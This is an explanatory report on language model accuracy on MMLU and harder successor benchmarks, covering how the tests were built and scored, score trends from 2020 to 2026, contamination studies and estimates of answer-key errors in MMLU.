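# Language Model Accuracy on Multitask Benchmarks: Trends, Label Errors and Forecasts

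## What is a multitask benchmark and how is accuracy on it scored?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. A multitask benchmark covers many subjects, so accuracy on it reflects breadth of knowledge rather than skill at one kind of task. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).

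They built it because the older tests had quickly become too easy. The best models passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and roughly matched people on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, about a year after its release. Both collections tested command of language more than knowledge. The models of 2020 had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites, but nobody had a good measure of how much of that material they could use.

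### The making of MMLU

Graduate and undergraduate students gathered 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in graduate admissions, or for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and a few appear at more than one level. For example, the high school psychology questions resemble those on an Advanced Placement exam, while the professional psychology questions draw on practice questions for a licensing exam.

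The students collected existing questions rather than writing new ones. This made such a broad test practical, but it also carried over mistakes from the sources, and some of the answer keys are wrong. It also raised the risk of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had memorised questions. They found no sign that it had, since it did no better in subjects where it could predict the wording of the questions more easily. They added that most questions came from PDFs or websites that keep the answers on a separate page. Neither observation applies to models trained after MMLU itself went online.

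The collection has three parts. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples, 1,540 form a validation set for tuning a model's settings, and 14,079 form the test set used for published scores. These add up to 15,904, four short of the stated total, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on software for running benchmarks, reports 14,042 questions per language in the multilingual version. These discrepancies are minor. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people, and the average is about 247.

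### From a question to a score

One high school mathematics question uses made-up units. Four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the test-taker has to convert 42 baps into daps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Forty-two baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps, so the correct answer is C.

To test a model on a question, the evaluator assembles a prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. The prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved questions from that subject, each with its correct letter. These examples always come from the same set of five. The new question and its four options come next, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". Including solved examples is called few-shot prompting, and a zero-shot prompt leaves them out.

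In this set-up, the model gives a probability for each possible next token instead of writing an explanation, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Suppose the model gives 0.20 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.45 to C and 0.15 to D, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The model's answer is C because it has the highest probability of the four, and it scores one point if C is correct. A probability of 0.99 on C would score the same. There is no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong answer.

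Changing the prompt can change a model's score by several points. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them. While preparing *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by almost 11 in the worst case. MMLU scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless the laboratories used the same prompt, and a gap of a point or two may be due to the prompt alone.

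The last step is to average the results, either over questions or over subjects. An average over questions divides all correct answers by all questions, so subjects with more questions count more. An average over subjects gives each subject's accuracy equal weight. If a model gets 90% in a subject with 100 questions and 60% in a subject with 900, its average is 63% over questions and 75% over subjects. Real gaps on MMLU are far smaller because the differences largely cancel out across 57 subjects, but a careful report states which average it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled theirs "average weighted accuracy", which fits an average over questions.

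### Chance level and the human yardsticks

A model that guesses blindly among four options gets 25% on average, and this chance level is the effective zero of the scale. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, which means they showed no usable knowledge in this format. The largest version scored 43.9%. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is s + (1 − s)/4, so a score of 43.9% corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. Real models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, which makes this a simplification, but the calculation gives a better sense of low scores than the raw percentage does.

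Hendrycks and colleagues also gave two human reference points. Workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, scored 34.5%, less than ten points above chance. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at approximately 89.8% without having experts sit the test. They used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, someone who does better than 95% of those who sit the exam, on the exams the questions came from. That accuracy is around 87% for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Where no such figure was available, they made "an educated guess".

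The estimate of 89.8% for human expert accuracy on MMLU is a weak standard of comparison. It describes an imaginary committee in which a strong medical candidate answers the medical questions, a strong law candidate the law questions, and so on through 57 subjects. Almost certainly no single person would come near 89.8% on the whole test. The estimate combines 95th-percentile results from real exams with guesses that have no stated margin of error. Those exams have official answer keys, while MMLU uses a selection of practice material with keys of mixed quality. The 95th percentile is also a convention, and the 90th or 99th would have given a different number. The estimate is good enough to show that a model at 60% was clearly well short of good specialists, but too rough to support a claim that a model has beaten human experts by a point or two.

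### Three harder successors

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. Wang and colleagues first ran eight small open models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. They then added problems from a science and mathematics study website and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. In the final set, 6,810 questions come from MMLU and 5,222 are new. The new ones make up 902 of the 969 engineering questions but none of the 1,101 law questions. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the extra wrong options. Experts checked the answers and removed questions that needed an image or did not suit the format. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and experts reviewed each one. Because they removed the bad options, only 83% of the questions still have ten, and the mean is 9.47, so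 the expected score from random guessing is closer to 11% than to the 10% people usually quote. The scoring also differs from MMLU's. The model writes out its reasoning, a program searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", and if the program finds nothing, it picks an option at random.

GPQA Diamond is much smaller, with 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is a subset of the 448 questions in GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists with a PhD or working towards one got 65% of the 448 right, or 74% leaving aside flaws they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite free use of the web and an average of more than 30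 minutes per question. Diamond keeps only the questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on Diamond, but these cannot be the original checkers' scores, because the selection rule gives the two specialists 100%. The rule should reduce errors in the answer key, since two specialists independently agreed with each question's author, but it also makes the checkers' own scores on Diamond biased.

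*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, HLE, with 2,500 public questions and a private set used to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer; about 14% include an image, and 41% are mathematics. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the paper. Each question was first tested on several leading models. All of them had to fail if it required an exact answer, and all but one if it was multiple-choice. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review, and reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these down in two rounds. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would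 take more than five minutes, so the organisers later offered a bounty for error reports and put more emphasis on auditing samples. OpenAI's o3-mini grades exact answers by judging whether each response is equivalent to the key.

The filter partly explains why the first HLE scores were so low. Blind guessing should earn at most 4.8% (a fifth of the 24% of questions that are multiple choice), and GPT-4o, one of the models used in the filter, scored 2.7%. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), notes that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. In September 2026 the organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the full HLE, GPQA Diamond and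 MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### Sampling error

Any test contains only some of the questions that it might have contained. Had the students picked a different 14,079 from the same sort of sources, every model's score would have moved a little. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones, the size of that movement follows from the binomial distribution. For an accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is

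SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 90% on MMLU's test set, p(1 − p) is 0.09. Dividing by the 14,079 questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0025, or about 0.25 percentage points. For a score of 94% on GPQA Diamond, p(1 − p) is 0.0564, and with 198 questions the standard error is 0.017, or about 1.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

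| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, test set | 14,079 | 90% | 0.25 | ±0.5 |
| MMLU, one subject of minimum size | 100 | 90% | 3.0 | ±5.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 90% | 0.27 | ±0.5 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 50% | 1.0 | ±2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 94% | 1.7 | ±3.3 |

Each question on Diamond is worth half a percentage point. Two models at 92% and 94% are four questions apart, and the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points if their errors were independent. Because both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, a question-by-question comparison is somewhat more precise, but a four-question gap is still weak evidence for ranking one above the other. For this reason, Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for HLE, groups models by statistical significance instead of raw score. The HLE results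 in *Nature* also include margins of error. GPT-5 scores 25.3 ± 1.7, which matches the 95% interval the formula gives for 2,500 questions.

The formula covers only the uncertainty that comes from which questions were sampled. Running a model several times on Diamond, as the Harbor team did with three trials, averages out randomness in the model's answers but adds no questions. The standard error also excludes the effects of changing the prompt, which can shift an MMLU score by many times 0.25 points, and of errors in the answer key, which would distort scores even on a test ten times as long.

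## How far and how fast has accuracy risen since 2020?

When MMLU came out in September 2020, the best model scored 48.9%. Two and a half years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the record has risen only about seven points since then. The table lists the main records, plus GPT-3's lower score, which most histories take as the starting point.

| Date | Model | MMLU score | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
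| Sept 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Five solved examples |
| Sept 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | No examples, after training on other question sets |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | Five solved examples |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | Five solved examples |
| Oct 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Five solved examples, after instruction tuning |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five solved examples |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | Vote over 32 written-out solutions |
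| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | Five solved examples, with written-out reasoning |
| Sept 2024 | o1 | 92.3% | Written-out reasoning, one attempt |
| April 2025 | o3, high setting | 93.3% | Written-out reasoning, no examples |

Hendrycks and colleagues measured both 2020 scores. The Gopher score comes from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) and the Chinchilla score from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), both from DeepMind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score and lists Google's Flan-PaLM as the previous best.

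The record after GPT-4 is harder to establish because the laboratories no longer tested in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 90.4% in one online score list, There's AI For That's *MMLU*, and 88.7% in another, CodeSOTA. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version, and 90.8% for o1 itself. The two columns appear to be swapped, since Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) list o1 at 92.3% in *MMLU-CF*. The o3 score comes from *OpenAI Simple Evals*, a summary of the results that OpenAI published with its testing code, *simple evals*, where it stopped adding new models in July 2025. CodeSOTA lists GPT-5.2 as the record holder, with 92.4% in February 2026, but its timeline omits both o1 and o3. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* is more careful, but it still combines tests with and without example questions.

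The pace changed sharply over these years:

| Period | Record at start and end | Points gained per year | Yearly fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2020 to Dec 2021 | 48.9% → 60.0% | 8.9 | 18% |
| Dec 2021 to March 2023 | 60.0% → 86.4% | 21.1 | 58% |
| March 2023 to Sept 2024 | 86.4% → 92.3% | 3.9 | 32% |
| Sept 2024 to April 2025 | 92.3% → 93.3% | 1.7 | 21% |

The last column matters because a model at 86.4% can gain only 13.6 more points. Rising from there to 92.3% in a year and a half removed 43% of the wrong answers. By this measure, progress after GPT-4 slowed to a bit more than half its earlier pace, whereas in raw points it slowed to less than a fifth. Some of the remaining answers are marked wrong only because MMLU's answer key is wrong, which a better model can't fix. The final row is based on a single point of difference and deserves little weight.

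### What drove each step

The first gains came from larger models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The smaller versions of GPT-3, which scored at chance level, had up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 175 billion. Even the largest had very uneven knowledge, scoring 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and still write that (1 + 1) × 2 = 3.

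Rae and colleagues trained six models on the same text for the same number of tokens, which isolated the effect of model size and the extra computation that comes with it. The largest, Gopher, has 280 billion parameters and beat the best of the five smaller models by more than 25% in relative terms on 79 of 152 tasks. The gains were largest in areas such as medicine, science and the humanities. They were much smaller in mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model on MMLU's high school mathematics questions.

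Size alone cannot explain Gopher's 16-point lead over GPT-3. Gopher has only 1.6 times as many parameters, and both models trained on about 300 billion tokens. Rae and colleagues attribute part of the lead to their dataset, which included a large share of books and excluded text they had filtered out as low-quality or duplicate.

Chinchilla then showed that models like Gopher were too big for the amount of text they had seen. The arithmetic needed to train a model is roughly

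C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed budget C can therefore afford a large model and little text, or a smaller model and more text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the equation

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N and D are each roughly proportional to the square root of C, so a budget four times as large should go to about twice the parameters (N) and twice the text (D).

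Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter. Chinchilla used about the same amount of compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 7.5 points higher than Gopher, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is the clearest evidence in MMLU's history of what causes accuracy to rise, because one laboratory changed the balance between model size and training text and kept nearly everything else the same. It also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this was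 less of a concern for MMLU than for tests of plain text prediction.

The next gain came from instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions or questions with good answers. Results from UnifiedQA had already hinted at its value. With 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question sets, UnifiedQA beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. Even a 60-million-parameter UnifiedQA model scored 29.3%, above the 26.0% of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Flan-PaLM scored 75.2%, compared with 70.7% for U-PaLM, which was built on the same Google model without instruction tuning. The 4.5-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect, since the two models also differ in other ways. Tuning on a few thousand tasks probably adds little knowledge, and much of the benefit may come from learning to use existing knowledge in an exam format.

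GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was 11.2 points above Flan-PaLM and 16.4 above GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model. The biggest jump in the table has no public explanation because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data.

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes down intermediate steps before it answers, came last and at first helped little. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent comparison of Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, found that chain-of-thought slightly lowered some MMLU scores, probably because most of the questions test recall.

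*Gemini* (2023) reports that a voting scheme raised Gemini Ultra's accuracy on MMLU from 84.0% with single answers to 90.0%, the first score of 90% on the benchmark. The model writes 32 solutions to each question. If enough of them agree, the most common answer counts; otherwise, the model's answer is the one it gives when asked only once. Google set the threshold for agreement using MMLU's validation questions. A plain vote over 32 solutions gave only 85.0%. The same scheme raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.3%, so GPT-4 was slightly ahead when both models gave single answers.

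OpenAI trained o1's reasoning directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI reported that o1 beat its ordinary model GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but the overall score rose only from 88.0% to 92.3%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 60.3% to 94.8%. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry. Models had been weak at calculation since GPT-3, and making them larger had helped little. Most of o1's improvement didn't show up on MMLU because the benchmark has too few calculation questions and scores were already too close to the maximum.

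### Tests with similar names

Score lists often mix up MMLU and its variants, which differ considerably in difficulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) ran the same ten models on samples from three of them. The models averaged 79% on MMLU, 63% on MMLU-Pro, and 81% on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts re-checked for errors. Two equally good models can therefore appear 18 points apart on a list that mixes the three.

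The multilingual versions of MMLU add to the confusion. OpenAI hired professional translators to translate the test questions into 14 languages for MMMLU, whereas it had used machine translation for GPT-4. Global-MMLU is a separate version in 42 languages. AnotherWrapper's *GMMLU Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 94% on Global-MMLU in September 2026, which is higher than every score in the table of records. That score is not an MMLU record because it is an average across many languages.

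Research papers also mix versions of MMLU. In the MMLU column of their main table, Zhao and colleagues use MMLU-Redux scores for seven of the 50 models and mark these in a footnote.

### The harder tests

The best MMLU-Pro score in the original 2024 paper was GPT-4o's 72.6%. By June 2026, two years later, Claude Fable 5 had scored 91.5%, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a news digest that took the figure from another leaderboard. That is a gain of about 9.5 points a year.

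GPQA's history starts in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 39% on the main set of 448 questions. Scores on that set are not directly comparable with scores on the Diamond subset. The best single source for Diamond scores is Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, because the company tested 138 models itself using the same method.

| Release | Model | GPQA Diamond, measured by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% |
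| Dec 2024 | o1 | 73.2% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 88.1% |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% |

From GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose about 26 points a year, faster than MMLU accuracy rose in its fastest period. Diamond accuracy went from 50% to more than 90% in 18 months, while MMLU accuracy took 39 months to go from 48.9% to 90%. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and found that o1 outscored them, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

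Scores on GPQA Diamond have had almost no room to rise since February 2026. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, which means it missed about seven of the 198 questions. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at Vals AI amounts to less than two questions. By September, 26 models on the Vals AI list had passed 90%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because the benchmark was saturated, meaning it no longer reliably separated the best ones.

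Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen faster than on any other benchmark. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.8% in early 2025, GPT-5 reached about 25% that summer, and by April 2026 the best models were above 50%, a rise of more than 30 points a year. However, the filter used to select the questions made the starting scores artificially low, so a new model with different weaknesses from the models used in the filter would have scored somewhat higher without being better overall. Laboratories also report scores both with and without web search, and a trend should use only one kind.

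### How much of the rise is familiarity with the test?

MMLU has been online since 2020, so a sceptic can argue that newer models score higher partly because they have seen the exam.

Models could have seen many MMLU questions online during training. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for a sample of the questions, used GPT-5 to judge whether a search result contained the same question, and found 45% of them. The true share is probably higher, because in a comparison with human checkers the method missed many questions that were online. The ten models averaged 85% on the questions it found and 75% on the rest.

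If memorisation explained that entire gap, it would add about 4.5 points to a typical MMLU score (45% of ten points). This rough figure is more likely too high than too low, because questions that appear on many study sites may be more standard and therefore easier. On eight of the study's 11 other benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the questions that were online. Removing such questions from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models.

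A more direct approach is to write a new exam. Zhao and colleagues, at Microsoft, built MMLU-CF (short for "contamination-free") by extracting 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages. They cleaned these, drew 50,000 with a chosen spread of difficulty, and kept 20,000 that three language models rated highly for quality and safety. GPT-4o then reworded each question, a program shuffled the options, and in about half the questions "None of the other choices" replaced one option. The researchers published half of the finished questions and keep the other 10,000 secret as the test set.

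Every model scored lower on the new exam. GPT-4o fell from 88.0% on MMLU to 73.4%, and o1 from 92.3% to 80.3%. Memorisation doesn't explain the whole drop, because the researchers chose harder questions than MMLU's. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on these questions before any changes, so 8.2 of its 14.6 lost points came from the choice of questions. Another 4.5 came from the "None of the other choices" option, which makes a question harder for anyone. Rewording and shuffling, which don't change the meaning, accounted for the remaining 1.9.

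Zhao and colleagues also made the same changes to MMLU itself, and this is the more telling result:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, reworded and shuffled | Loss | Loss from the same changes on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 67.3% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 65.2% | 2.9 | 2.0 |

If a model had memorised MMLU's wording or the order of its options, these changes should hurt it more on MMLU than on less familiar questions. The extra loss on MMLU is only about 1 to 1.6 points. The full loss of 3 or 4 points is a more cautious estimate of the effect of memorisation, because the MMLU-CF questions also came from public web pages and models may have memorised some of them too.

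The researchers also tested whether models had memorized test material word for word. They gave 40 models questions without the answer options and checked whether they reproduced the original options. About a tenth of the models reproduced 1% to 5% of the options tested, and the rest reproduced less than 1%.

A model might still remember an answer when the question is reworded. The best evidence that memory doesn't explain the gains on MMLU is that models also improved by similar amounts on MMLU-CF, whose test questions are secret. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, the score rose by 20.9 points on MMLU and 22.1 on MMLU-CF. For other pairs of models, a little less of the improvement carried over. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo, the gains were 15.1 and 12.2 points, so about four fifths did. The top five models ranked in the same order on both tests, but the order changed further down, where Qwen2-72B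 and Gemma-2-9B each fell seven places on MMLU-CF. MMLU may well overstate the accuracy of models like these.

People sometimes cite *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja et al., 2024) as further evidence that MMLU scores are inflated. The study tested ten open models on the original test and on two versions with shuffled answer options. It counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, then averaged the results for the two shuffles. On this measure, Llama-3-70B-instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma-7B from 51.7% to 38.0%.

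Because the new score requires two correct answers, it can never be higher than the original, and lucky guesses alone will lower it. Suppose again that a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest. It gets s + (1 − s)/4 right on one test and s + (1 − s)/16 right on both. For Llama-3-70B-instruct, an original score of 80.3% gives s = 0.737 and a predicted score of 75.4%, almost exactly what Gupta and colleagues found. For Gemma-7B the prediction is 39.6%, and for all ten models it is within four points of the measured score. The drops therefore mostly reflect how many of the original correct answers were guesses. The rest may come from a preference for certain letters or from the loss of a helpful order, since more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical sequence, such as numbers from small to large.

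Laboratories might also exaggerate their own results. Epoch AI, a research group, checked this for GPQA Diamond by comparing published scores with its own tests of one leading model from each of eight companies. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's (Mistral Large) to 2.8 points above (Llama 4 Maverick), and none of the differences was statistically significant. This rules out gross exaggeration, but six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. The comparison could have missed a small, consistent exaggeration, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a company would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

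Other independent checks broadly agree with developers' scores. OpenAI reported 83.3% for o3 on Diamond, and Vals AI measured 84.1%. OpenAI's figure for o1, 77.3%, was four points above Vals AI's, but OpenAI had let the model reason for as long as it could. An outside test can also produce a low score even when the developer has reported its own results honestly. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* found that Gemini Pro returned an answer to only 28% of MMLU's questions on human sexuality. Outside tests cannot detect memorisation, since a model that has memorised a test will do equally well whoever runs it.

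o1 scored 48.4 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Subtracting the highest of these estimates, 4.5 points, leaves about nine tenths of that rise. The 6.9-point rise after GPT-4 is much less certain, because a change of procedure raised Gemini Ultra's score by six points and familiarity may add several more. MMLU alone cannot show how much the best models improved after early 2023.

Scores on the harder tests rose by far more than these effects could produce. GPQA Diamond's questions have been public since 2023, so models may have memorised some of them, but a memorised answer should not depend on working through the problem. On the Vals AI list, Grok 4 Fast scored 62.1% without written-out reasoning and 85.4% with it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 67.4% to 75.3%. Most other models that Vals AI tested both ways gained between 4 and 20 points, but a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash lost five.

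## How many MMLU questions have a wrong or unusable answer key?

In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained tested SmartGPT, its host's own prompting framework, on MMLU and found faults in the test. Some questions lacked context needed to answer them, some had ambiguous options, and some had the wrong answer in the key. The host called for a professional organisation to build and check benchmarks. Erenrich reported similar problems in a Medium post the same year.

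In an online discussion of the video, MMLU's first author Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, guessed that 1% to 2% of the questions had label errors. He added that people find such errors in almost every major dataset, and that the rate is very roughly 10% in most four-option language tests built with Mechanical Turk workers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of 3.3% across ten widely used image, text and audio test sets, and 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

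### The MMLU-Redux study

The Stanford AI Lab describes checking a benchmark of this size by hand as prohibitively expensive, because each subject needs its own specialists. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) therefore sampled 100 random questions per subject, and 14 experts checked them for errors. The first version of the study covered 30 subjects. The final version, published in April 2025, covers all 57, and its 5,700 questions make up MMLU-Redux.

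The experts used a decision tree to check whether each question was clear and complete, then whether the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched MMLU's key. They put each question that failed a step into one of five categories. The counts below come from the 30 subjects in the first version, where 258 of 3,000 questions were flawed.

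| Error type | Example from MMLU | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. | 85 |
| Unclear options | Astronomy options that should contain 10¹⁶ read "1016". | 24 |
| No correct option | A professional psychology question has 0.42 where the source has 0.12. | 30 |
| Several correct options | A formal logic key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing. | 35 |
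| Wrong key | A virology question asks how best to prevent future Ebola outbreaks. The key says to send in EU and US army teams, but the correct answer is to rebuild health infrastructure and train staff. | 84 |

Each question counts only once, under the first fault in the tree that applies to it. A question with both missing context and a wrong key counts as unclear, so the number of wrong keys may be slightly too low.

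The experts also looked for each question's original source. If the source's answer differs from MMLU's, that is strong evidence of a copying mistake, and spotting it takes little knowledge of the subject. But the experts could not find several of the philosophy questions anywhere. On a question about the extent to which people in Ethiopia saw political parties as corrupt in 2013, Our World in Data supported MMLU's key, while Transparency International's survey contradicted it.

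### From the sample to the whole test

In the final version, 338 of the 5,700 questions are flawed, or 5.9%. This is not yet an estimate for MMLU as a whole, because the sample gives every subject the same weight while the subjects range from 100 test questions to 1,534. To correct for this, each subject's error rate has to count in proportion to its size:

ε = Σ (Nₛ / N) × eₛ

Here ε is the flaw rate of the whole test, Nₛ is the number of test questions in subject s, N is the total number of test questions, and eₛ is the share of flawed questions in that subject's sample. The result is 6.49%, or about 910 questions. These flaws limit how high a model can score.

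Weighting raises the estimate mainly because of professional law. Law makes up less than 2% of the sample but 11% of the test, and 18 of its 100 sampled questions were flawed. That implies about 276 flawed law questions, or 30% of all flawed questions in MMLU. The rate for the other 56 subjects together is about 5.1%.

| Subject | Test questions | Flawed in sample of 100 | Most common error type | Estimated flawed questions |
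|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Wrong key (33) | 95 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Unclear question (14) | 42 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Wrong key (21) | 25 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | Several correct options (11) | 276 |
| Business ethics | 100 | 14 | Unclear question (14) | 14 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 13 | Several correct options (9) | 16 |
| Human aging | 223 | 12 | Unclear question (12) | 27 |
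| Miscellaneous | 783 | 10 | Unclear question or no correct option (4 each) | 78 |

The 2024 version of the paper gives a higher rate, "more than 9%", because it covers only the first 30 subjects. Even for those subjects the figure is slightly off, since 258 out of 3,000 is 8.6% and weighting by subject size gives 10.0%. The 27 subjects added later had a much lower rate, about 3%, which brought the overall figure down.

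Because the experts checked only 100 questions per subject, the estimate of 6.49% has a sampling error. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from each subject:

SE = √( Σ (Nₛ / N)² × eₛ(1 − eₛ) / 100 )

The standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.5% to 7.5%, or about 770 to 1,050 flawed questions. Professional law accounts for around 70% of the variance because its true error rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 25%. The most efficient way to narrow the interval would be to check the remaining 1,434 law questions, which would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points.

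### Uneven errors

Virology, logical fallacies and college chemistry account for 108 of the 258 flawed questions in the first 30 subjects. Fourteen of the 30 subjects had three or fewer flawed questions, and philosophy, college physics, high school geography and high school US history had none. A subject with no flawed questions in a sample of 100 could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

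A score in a single subject can therefore be much less reliable than the overall score. A model with perfect knowledge of the material will often be marked wrong in virology but should lose almost no points in high school geography.

Wrong keys alone affect about 1.4% of the test, which is within the range Hendrycks guessed, so the guess was good if it was only about wrong keys. Most flawed questions have a different problem, such as missing information or two equally good options, and the 2023 complaints already included these problems.

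### Causes of the errors

Many errors arose when questions were converted from their original pages to MMLU's format. In college chemistry, questions that ran over several lines often broke apart, so that a piece of the question became option A and the original option D disappeared. One correct option in high school biology is just "0", and a college biology question contains its own answer. Virology has many wrong keys on easy questions, such as which term describes a pandemic. Most of its questions come from the student resources of one textbook, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the conversion introduced the errors, which is more plausible than the textbook getting such easy questions wrong.

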